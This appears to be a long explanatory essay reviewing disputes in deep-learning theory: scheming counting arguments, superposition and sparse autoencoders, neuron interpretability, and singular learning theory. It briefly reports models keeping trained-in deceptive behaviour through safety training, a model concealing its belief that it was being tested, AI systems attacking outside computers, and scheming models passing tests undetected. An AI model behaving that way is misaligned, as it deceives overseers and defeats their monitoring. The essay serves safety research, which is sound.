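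Experiments on goals have given mixed evidence. In one, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went right, so it had learned the wrong goal. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem, even though many other wrong goals still fitted the training data. Byrnes replied that such agents are far too limited to scheme. Hubinger pointed to experiments at Anthropic in which language models kept a hidden harmful behaviour through safety training. The researchers had trained the behaviour in deliberately, so the result shows that deception can survive safety training, but not that training produces it unintentionally.

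The debate changed some minds. One LessWrong reviewer grudgingly rated Belrose and Pope's post +9 for its central point, then lowered the rating to +1 after reading Byrnes's reply. The reviewer still thought "you don't get what you train for" was a poor general argument, because it would also rule out many things that deep learning does successfully.

In May 2026, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* revived the dispute with an old geometry puzzle. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to choose the chord, so the answer depends on the method. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw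 the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of choosing an AI's goals. The author answered that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution often produces legs. The author accepted that counting possibilities provides some evidence, but thought it should carry less weight the less the count reflects how developers train AIs.

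## Superposition and sparse autoencoders: a dispute still under way

If researchers could look inside a network and read its goals, they would not need to estimate the number of possible schemers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find a network's working parts and explain what each one does. They succeeded with the modular addition circuit, where the task was tiny and its mathematics fully understood. In a language model, the natural parts to examine are the neurons, the hidden units between the attention steps, but many of them seemed to have no single function. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

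Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping the features. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean".

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two units and the network needs to track three features, A, B and C, each either active (1) or inactive (0). It could give one unit to A, one to B, and ignore C. Or it could give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120° apart:

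A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the active features. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds the results. When only A is active, the reading for A is 1, but the readings for B and C are −0.5 instead of 0. This error is called interference. A ReLU removes it here because it is negative.

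| Active features | Activations | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly unless two or more features are active together, so it suits features that are rarely active. If each is active with probability p, independently of the others, the average squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Ignoring C and always guessing its average value gives an average squared error of p(1 − p). The two errors are equal when p is 1/3. At p = 0.5, overlapping gives more than twice the error of ignoring C (0.56 against 0.25), while at p = 0.05 it gives about a twelfth of the error (0.004 against 0.048).

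The example does not show that training would find the triangle. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the networks kept the most important ones on perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and then as triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. Without the ReLU, the networks never stored more features than they had dimensions, because negative readings then counted as errors.

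A real layer has many more dimensions than a plane, so it can hold many more directions that barely interfere with each other. In 10,000 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically interfere by only about 0.01, positive or negative. Other researchers had suggested superposition before, but Elhage and colleagues were the first to demonstrate it clearly in trained networks. They cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

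### Recovering features with a dictionary

If a layer's activations are sums of a few features from a long list, it might be possible to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each set of activations x as a few active items from a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction of length 1, each f is the strength of that item, which cannot be negative, and b is a constant. Training minimizes

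(squared difference between x and x̂) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, while the second penalizes every active item, which keeps most items at zero. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions but worse reconstruction.

Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of its activations, and focused on the one with 4,096. A person rated how well they could explain what each neuron or feature responded to, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12. Strengthening a feature for Arabic script made the model write Arabic. In 2024 Adly Templeton and others at Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they strengthened one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The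 interpretability company Goodfire released a desktop interface, described in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, that let anyone adjust such features in an open model.

These results encouraged people to accept four claims together. The first, that networks can overlap features, was already established in small networks. The others were that large models do this throughout, that the dictionary a sparse autoencoder learns recovers the variables the model computes with, and that this dictionary helps safety work. Some people hoped for a complete list of a model's features, which they could search for dangerous ones.

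The evidence that superposition is widespread was mostly that many neurons looked polysemantic, and Bricken and colleagues had themselves found that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. In their example, a model has one on-off neuron and four equally likely contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires in two contexts, even though the model has no second feature direction for it to overlap with.

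The triangle example shows a weakness in the cause claim. Suppose A and B often occur together, which puts the activations at (0.5, 0.87). Describing this point as A plus B adds 2 to the penalty term, while using a single dictionary item that points at (0.5, 0.87) adds only 1. The autoencoder can therefore lower its loss by adding an item for "A and B", even if the network has no such variable.

### Simple detectors and untrained networks

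In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of dictionary features on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They compared detectors built on these features with linear probes, which are weighted sums of the raw activations fitted to labelled examples. They cared most about kinds of prompt missing from the detectors' training data, because a detector that relies on a few of the model's own concepts should work better on those than one that can pick up any accidental cue.

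The linear probes performed better than detectors built from dictionary features. A single feature could not separate even the training prompts. A detector using about twenty features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probes on unfamiliar prompts. The team reduced its work on autoencoders as a result of this and related studies.

A broader study of probes had tested conditions in which dictionary features ought to help, such as very few examples or many wrong labels. On average, probes using these features did worse than ordinary logistic regression in every condition. According to the LessWrong post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers kept finding promising results for autoencoders, but the advantage disappeared when they looked harder for a strong simple method.

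To test the cause claim directly, researchers trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. On the usual summary metrics, the resulting features scored about as well as those from trained transformers, possibly because text itself consists of sparse features that a random network largely preserves. Some features from trained models clearly reflected learned computation, but they could not be identified from the scores. A good score is therefore not evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own variables.

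Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each had only 30% of their features in common. Autoencoders with the penalty that Bricken's group had used were more consistent across starting weights than the newer type. If a model has one true list of features, two dictionaries that mostly differ cannot both contain it.

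*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML, tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading types recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, while reproducing about 71% of the variation in the data. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, yet training rewards only reconstruction and sparsity.

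Sparse autoencoders also do not reconstruct activations very accurately. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power, and sometimes less than a hundredth. Papers often reported the rise in loss on a linear scale, which made the damage look small. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because low losses take much more computing power to reach.

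### The defenders' replies

Sam Marks of Anthropic thought the probing experiments tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce detectors that generalize better than ordinary probes, because limiting a classifier to a few sensible concepts doesn't guarantee that it improves. He also thought that when a simple method beats autoencoders, people should often conclude that the task never needed interpretability, rather than that autoencoders are a bad interpretability method.

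Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that he had changed his mind because of more than one experiment. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, autoencoders had shown many technical faults, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. He thought that if the method were as good as people had hoped, finding uses for it should not be so hard. He seems right about the use claim, but Marks's objection still applies to the cause claim, which needs tests like the ones with random networks and different seeds.

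A commenter on the same post argued that a linear probe learns the benchmark's definition of "harmful intent", whereas the model may use a slightly different concept. An autoencoder that found the model's concept exactly could then score lower than the probe. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, for example whether it will refuse a request.

The defenders' best evidence comes from interventions. Marks and others trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier relied on gender. They then identified the dictionary features related to gender and switched them off, after which the classifier relied much more on profession. They needed no examples that separated gender from profession, whereas a probe would have. But deleting gendered words from the biographies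 later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that this made the task less impressive, and he became less confident that the method would work on harder ones. He still thinks interpretability has an advantage on problems of this kind, since in some cases nobody may be able to collect the separating examples.

Interventions like this one and the Golden Gate Bridge one show that a direction affects the output in a meaningful way, but not that the model uses that direction as a unit. Another commenter reported that subtracting the average activations for one class of text from those for another also gives a direction that steers a model well.

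The two sides ended up closer than their exchange suggests. One of the DeepMind researchers described autoencoders as a neat way to make partial sense of activations, more like a clustering algorithm than a method for finding a model's true directions. Marks agreed and said he had always treated them that way. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues similarly argue that autoencoders may be worse than simple methods for acting on known concepts but are especially good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. This position gives up the strong version of the cause claim in order to keep a version of the use claim.

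### The return to neurons

While autoencoders were losing support, some researchers went back to studying neurons, which the autoencoders' dictionary features were supposed to replace. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that tracing a model's behaviour through neurons takes no more units than tracing it through dictionary features. If so, researchers have less reason to accept the errors that dictionaries introduce.

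In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, challenged the scope claim. He works at Goodfire, which had retired its autoencoder interface that February, and he had helped find the original evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah had studied an image network, InceptionV1, in which a car feature appeared to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron retrieves it, and that he knows of no other published example.

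His alternative explanation is that neurons grow by association. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might take its inputs for an arbitrary mixture. He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of those in the new version's last layer were. This is a stronger argument than reinterpreting old examples, because if the original mixed concepts for lack of space, a new version of the same size should mix them too.

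Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B. About 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. Cammarata says the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

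His colleagues published more systematic measurements in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a model made of many small blocks, called experts, with a router that sends each token to a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. Replacing a removed neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description undid 73% of the damage that could be undone, at least where the neuron fired strongly. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

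The first outside check came 18 days later in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026). The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if each neuron is easy to understand, explaining one prediction may take more neurons as models grow. The group also calculated that the model Tigges and colleagues had used keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, if you count an expert that is always on. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The group has not yet tested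 Cammarata's 90% figure.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied the same question in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of a Gospel. It is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

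This weakens the inference from mixed inputs to superposition, but the definition of a clean neuron has changed in the process. A neuron that fires for both hacking and the Gospel of John would still raise false alarms if used to detect hacking. In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested such uses. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as dictionary features had performed worse than linear probes. Neurons also worked about as well as trained methods for steering models, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

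Other studies contradict the picture of clean neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even the neurons most strongly tied to a concept were consistently polysemantic in several language models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons were a poor basis for explaining AlexNet, but AlexNet is an image network from 2012, and Cammarata's argument allows for messy older architectures. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that the Goodfire results depend on the prompts used, whereas a main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unusual situations.

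None of the neuron studies refutes the existence claim, and clean neurons would not rule out superposition even in large models. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, and each adds its own fixed direction to a shared list of 4,096 numbers that the layers use to pass information to one another. At most 4,096 directions in that space can be perpendicular, so the neurons' outputs have to overlap there, even if each neuron responds to only one thing. Cammarata's argument is about whether single neurons mix unrelated things, so it doesn't address this kind of overlap.

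### A change of priorities

The two best-known industry interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, when Nanda, Engels and colleagues called for work on concrete safety problems with measurable progress in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to decompose models into interpretable components, and now favours research likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months.

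Lindsey's reasons concern both the models and the methods. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less from reading their output. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. After real incidents, such as AI systems attacking computers outside their tests, investigators need to find out quickly what a model was "thinking".

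The announcement bears on only part of the use claim, and not on whether models overlap their features. It is evidence that a team with strong reasons to want a full decomposition no longer expects one to be useful soon enough.

One increasingly popular method is itself an autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The descriptions are far easier to use than a list of dictionary items. But training rewards reconstruction rather than truth, the same weakness that the artificial-data test exposed in sparse autoencoders,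 so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence.

### Another dispute about the measuring tool

Measurement choices have affected the results here, as they did in the information bottleneck dispute, where whether a layer seemed to discard information depended on how researchers had blurred its activations. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 in 2023, and about 90% of neuron poles had one main function in 2026. Part of that difference comes from the tools. Researchers now look at a neuron's output as well as its inputs, give more weight to strong activations, and use agents that can run many experiments on a single neuron. These are reasonable choices, but each makes neurons look cleaner.

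Unclear definitions also complicate both disputes. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature" but did not commit to any. Until researchers agree on one, nobody can say exactly what a perfect dictionary would contain, or whether "do it yourself" and "diy" count as one feature or two.

However, the comparison fails, partly because the models differ. The 2023 figure came from a one-layer model and the 2026 figure from a modern one with 32 billion weights. In Cammarata's image networks, changing the architecture alone made a large difference. Some of the disagreement may therefore arise because each side is right about a different network.

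The other difference is that people can check these claims without first agreeing on a measure. The true information in an ordinary layer was either infinite or constant, so no one could show that any estimator was the right one. Researchers can test a description of a neuron by using it to predict which new texts will activate the neuron and what will change if they switch it off. They could run the same tests on dictionary features and neurons, in the same model and on the same texts, including deliberately unusual ones. So far, each group has mostly chosen its own tests.

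## How to weigh a new mechanistic theory

People who want to build a monitor or choose a research project have to judge theories on early evidence, before disputes like the one over neurons and dictionaries are settled. Several researchers have proposed standards for doing so.

### Proposed standards and their weaknesses

Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to prefer broad explanatory theories to narrow ad hoc hypotheses. They borrow the distinction from the philosopher Karl Popper, who criticized hypotheses added to a theory only to make it agree with an awkward result. For example, an explanation that applies only to double descent is narrow, while one that corrects the general account of bias and variance is broad because it has consequences for many other models. They also recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish their prediction and planned analysis before running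 the experiment.

They respond to three objections. The first is that some people do research purely out of curiosity. They accept this, but think most deep learning researchers want their work to be useful eventually. The second is that everyone already works this way, but they find that typical papers on these effects do not follow their recommendations. The third and hardest is that nobody can know in advance which theory will be useful. They answer that a noisy estimate is better than a random one, and that funders and researchers make such estimates all the time.

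A theory's breadth is weaker evidence that it is true than it seems. The information bottleneck and flat minima were broad theories from the start, and both failed as general explanations. Their breadth usefully gave critics more places to test them, but in 2017 it was no sign that either theory was true. Preregistration would have helped more, though it suits testing a theory better than the open-ended exploration that produces one.

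Simon and colleagues put more weight on numbers. They call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion. It would describe training through coarse averages and predict what usually happens, whereas the older bounds gave guarantees for the worst case. They list seven requirements for such a theory, from mathematical precision to usefulness. Two are especially easy for an outsider to check. Simple experiments should be able to refute the theory's predictions, and its supporters should say where it stops applying. Stating those limits would have helped with the vaguely worded hypothesis about double descent.

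In *Quick Paper Review*, the sceptical review mentioned earlier, LawrenceC objects that learning mechanics has mostly explained already known effects. Its one clear practical success is the rules for reusing settings in wider networks, which engineers could also have found by trial and error or from very simple models. Researchers in learning mechanics also do not try to work out which algorithm a particular network has learned, so the theory could not be used to audit one.

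A commenter replied that the failure is informative, because if good theories of the learning process cannot explain large language models, the explanation probably lies in the training data. LawrenceC answered that the random-label experiment had already shown in 2016 that a theory has to take the data into account, and that toy models of superposition had been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading AI company uses tools derived from them. But people can find uses for a tool while the theory behind it is still in doubt, as they did with sparse autoencoders.

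LawrenceC's standard is that a theory claiming to explain large parts of deep learning should offer a clear new insight that older learning theory lacked. Without one, it should face scepticism that only interesting experimental results can overcome. In 2017 the information bottleneck had both a new idea and striking plots, but the plots depended on the activation function and the choice of bins. So a theory's novelty is weak evidence that it is true, even though it is a good reason to examine the theory.

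### Five questions to ask

The disputes suggest five more specific questions, listed here roughly from the cheapest to answer to the most expensive.

| Question | What it can reveal | Dispute it would have shortened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the result survive another measuring method? | The method created the result | Information bottleneck, where new bins removed most of the compression |
| Does it disappear in a network with random weights? | The result comes from the data or architecture, not from learning | Sparse autoencoders, which scored about as well on untrained networks |
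| Does it hold in a larger model? | The result is limited to small networks | Lottery tickets, which failed on ImageNet without rewinding |
| Does changing the proposed cause change the effect? | Something else is the cause | Double descent, where the size and number of trees had changed on the same axis |
| Did anyone predict it in advance? | The explanation was fitted to the result afterwards | Flat minima, where predictions for each training setting would have exposed the reversals |

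The random-network control often takes little work, because some developers publish the untrained copy of a model along with the trained one. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, completes strings of nested brackets. They fitted linear readouts to its activations. One readout, for how deeply the brackets were nested, explained 86% of the variation before the model was trained. Another, for the distance to the most recent unclosed bracket, explained 3% before training and 68% afterwards, so only this second result is evidence that the model learned something.

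Predicting a result in advance may take little computing, but it requires a theory precise enough to be proved wrong. Ungrokking is probably the best example in these disputes, although the theory that predicted it was still incomplete.

### How far one result should move an opinion

Suppose a reader thinks a new theory has one chance in five of being right about a cause, which is odds of 1:4. After a new result, the reader updates these odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the theory is right divided by its probability if the theory is wrong.

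The first demonstration has a ratio of 3, so the odds become 3:4 and the probability rises from 20% to 43%. The ratio is low because people usually design a theory to fit a result they have already seen, or one much like it. A wrong theory can easily fit such a result too, as the count of prime-numbered weights did.

Next, someone repeats the measurement with another method, which gives the same result five times out of six if the theory is right but only once in six if it is wrong.

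| Second method | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Probability that the theory is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees | 5 | 15:4 | 79% |
| Disagrees | 0.2 | 0.6:4 | 13% |

The second measurement matters more than the first demonstration, and it might take only an afternoon. But the ratio of 5 holds only if the two methods fail for different reasons. Two measurements using equal-width bins would both have shown compression in tanh layers, so the ratio for their agreement would have been close to 1.

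Rerunning the original program also has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim about the cause, so the probability of that claim would stay at about 43%. The same rerun could be strong evidence that the effect exists. A reader therefore needs separate odds for existence, scope, cause and use.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is a good test of these questions because alignment researchers already want to use it and the evidence is still coming in. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with students and collaborators over about twenty years. It is a theory of Bayesian learning, in which a learner assigns a probability to every possible set of weights and updates those probabilities as data arrive, rather than settling on one set.

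Different weights can give a neural network the same function, although classical statistics usually assumes that different weights give different functions. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) gives the example of a ReLU unit whose input is always negative. The unit always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can have any value without changing what the network does.

The theory measures this kind of freedom with the learning coefficient, λ. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero. If the loss is a sum of ten squares, one for each of ten weights, λ is 5. If two of the weights have no effect, the loss is a sum of eight squares and λ is 4. Specifying the weights takes about λ more bits each time ε is halved, so a solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that it has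 a short description.

The main formula combines accuracy and simplicity in a quantity called free energy:

free energy ≈ n × L + λ × log n

Here n is the number of examples, L is the average loss and log is the natural logarithm. A Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lowest free energy. The table compares an accurate but complicated solution with a simpler, slightly less accurate one.

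| Examples | Accurate solution (L = 0.010, λ = 50) | Simple solution (L = 0.012, λ = 10) | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 100 + 461 = 561 | 120 + 92 = 212 | Simple |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 + 691 = 10,691 | 12,000 + 138 = 12,138 | Accurate |

The preference switches at about 250,000 examples, because the loss term grows in proportion to n while log n grows very slowly.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies this to alignment. Suppose the accurate solution is the behaviour developers want, and the simple one is a shortcut that gives the right answer in most training examples. With too little data, the learner adopts the shortcut, even though the intended behaviour fits the data best. If ordinary training works similarly, a perfect specification would not guarantee the intended behaviour.

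The theory also offers an answer to the original puzzle of generalization. For a Bayesian learner with a large number n of training examples, the expected loss on new examples exceeds the best achievable loss by about λ/n. In a classical model, λ is half the number of weights. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights and ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, so the excess loss would be about 10, which is worse than guessing evenly among the 1,000 labels (a loss of 6.9). If many changes to a network's weights leave its output unchanged, λ can be far smaller, which would resolve the puzzle. But the theorem applies to an average over all possible networks, weighted by their probability given the data, whereas engineers train a single network with SGD.

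### What the tests have found

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model. Researchers estimate it with a sampler that adds noise to gradient descent, so the weights vary around their trained values. The estimate increases with the average rise in loss.

The method of estimation brings back an old problem. The true λ is immune to the rescaling objection that undermined simple measures of flatness. In the one-unit network with loss (w₁ × w₂ − 1)², λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). But the estimate depends on how the sampler is set. According to a formula that Ji and colleagues use, a direction in which the loss has second derivative c contributes

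½ × kc / (1 + kc)

where k is larger when the sampler allows the weights to move farther or penalizes a rise in loss more heavily. In the example, c is 4 at the first minimum and about 200 at the second. With k = 100, both estimates are about 0.50, as they should be. With k = 0.1, they are 0.14 and 0.48, so the estimate is mostly measuring sharpness again.

Researchers have checked the sampler on models where they know the true answer, with mixed results. Daniel Murfet, who leads much of the work on applying the theory to neural networks, discussed these checks in a 2024 interview by Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He was surprised that the estimates were fairly accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. He said "we have basically no idea" how accurate the estimates are for language models. He trusted changes in the estimate during training more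 than its absolute value.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) estimated λ for polynomials, where the exact value is known, and the estimates were too low. The paper suggests that models can behave more simply than expected when their inputs come from a limited range. That may be true, but then the sampler was not measuring the theoretical λ. *From Global to Local* (2025) says that existing proofs that the sampler works rely on assumptions that probably fail for neural networks.

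A different measuring method gave more encouraging results. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, rounded the weights of Pythia models more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. As predicted, models with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding. The relationship was almost linear over long stretches of training (R² of at least 0.98), in models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

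This is real support, but less than the 0.98 suggests. In most of these models both quantities rose steadily during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily will be strongly correlated. Urdshals and colleagues also left some saved copies out of the line fits. Their estimates of λ were only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, which they list as a serious problem.

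Ji and colleagues ran a stricter test on a larger model than most earlier work had used. They first used interventions alone to identify 26 of Pythia-1B's 144 components (attention heads and blocks of neurons) that complete brackets. For example, removing the information about which brackets were open cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing an equal amount of random information hardly changed it. They then asked whether the components that mattered most also had the highest estimated λ.

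The two rankings had a moderate correlation of 0.64, but this fell to 0.16 on brackets in ordinary text, where the researchers had not worked out the circuit. They also followed the components through training. Changes in the curvature around a component had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in how much that component mattered. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced the component's own effect with the trend for the median component, so most of the agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model.

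They also found that the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its own size, far enough to change the model's predictions. When they restricted the sampler tightly enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the restriction. They therefore used their own method, which kept the predictions nearly unchanged. The theory's distinctive claim is that ordinary curvature misses something important, but in one set of these measurements, everything beyond curvature made up only about 0.03% of the estimate at this scale.

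Interventions also provide some evidence. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used the theory to decide which training examples to give more weight. In a language model with 3 million parameters, they sped up or delayed the formation of an induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. An obvious rival explanation is that a network may simply learn a pattern sooner when it sees more examples of it.

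The result of their second experiment is harder to explain without the theory. They trained small transformers to recognize correctly nested brackets, using data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule checks the nesting, and the other checks only that there are as many closing brackets as opening ones, so it accepts ")(". The theory predicts that raising λ for one rule makes networks less likely to learn it. Wang and Murfet calculated which examples would raise λ for one rule and retrained the networks with new data chosen accordingly, and the share that learned each rule shifted. They still call the link between SGD and Bayesian learning a hypothesis.

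Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) came closest to an advance prediction in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained transformers with 2.65 million weights to predict the next output in short lists of inputs and outputs that followed a linear rule. Each rule came from a fixed set, so a network could either memorize the set or use ridge regression, which works for any linear rule. When the set contained between 16 and 128 rules, networks first moved towards ridge regression and then switched to memorizing.

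The free energy formula can explain this if memorizing is more accurate but has a higher λ that grows with the number of rules. The estimates of λ did grow, and they passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where the detour began. But other researchers had already reported the detour, so the theory did not predict it, and two details did not fit. The estimates stopped growing once there were more than 32 rules. The formula also implies that networks should always memorize eventually, but those trained on 362 rules or more never left ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including insufficient training, but could not decide between them.

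Grokking is also an awkward case, because the formula predicts that learners move from simple solutions to complicated ones as data accumulate, whereas a grokking network starts with the complicated one. Carroll and colleagues say that smaller terms left out of the formula could account for this. They might, but a theory that needs those terms to explain its best-known example is harder to refute.

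Murfet co-authored the studies led by Carroll, Urdshals and Wang, so most of the favourable evidence comes from one overlapping group. The theorems about Bayesian learning are solid. A similar trade-off plausibly affects the training of small networks. For large language models, the claim that estimates of λ reveal which algorithm a model has learned needs much better evidence, starting with a sampler that others can check.

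### Acting before a theory is settled

How sure developers need to be of a theory before acting on it depends on the consequences of being wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an extra monitor costs 1 unit to run and prevents 10 units of damage if the theory behind it is right. Even if the theory has only a 13% chance of being right, the expected benefit is 1.3 units, so the monitor is worth running. Now suppose developers want to remove an existing safeguard because a theory implies it is unnecessary. They save 1 unit if the theory is right and lose 100 if it is wrong. With a 79% chance that the theory is right, the expected loss is about 20 units, and removing the safeguard is worthwhile only if that chance is above 99%.

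The same theory can therefore justify adding a check long before it can justify removing one. This assumes the new check does not make people careless about the others, which is a common way for an easily added safeguard to cause harm.

Sometimes a theory leads to a method that can be tested directly, so nobody needs to know whether the theory is right. Sharpness-aware minimization, for example, came from the flat-minima theory, and anyone can find out whether it improves a model by training with and without it. Engineers can test rules for transferring a learning rate from a small network to a large one by training the large one. They can test a monitor for harmful requests on labelled requests that its developers did not use to build it.

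Hoogland's account of the steam engine describes the same approach. After a boiler explosion killed ten people in Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests before use, decades before thermodynamics was developed. Hoogland uses this history to argue that safety eventually requires theory, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use it to argue against the view that trial and error will be enough for alignment. They note that technology becomes dangerous when people push it far beyond the conditions they have tested. That seems right, but the valves were still worth installing before the theory existed.

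Validation without a theory fails when nobody can collect the cases that matter. Engineers can test a boiler by raising the pressure above any it will reach in use. But a scheming model would pass every ordinary test, and there are no confirmed examples to label. Researchers can train hidden behaviour into a model on purpose and see whether a monitor finds it. This is much better than no test, but whether the result carries over depends on how closely planted behaviour resembles behaviour that arises by itself, and judging that requires a correct theory of the mechanisms behind both.

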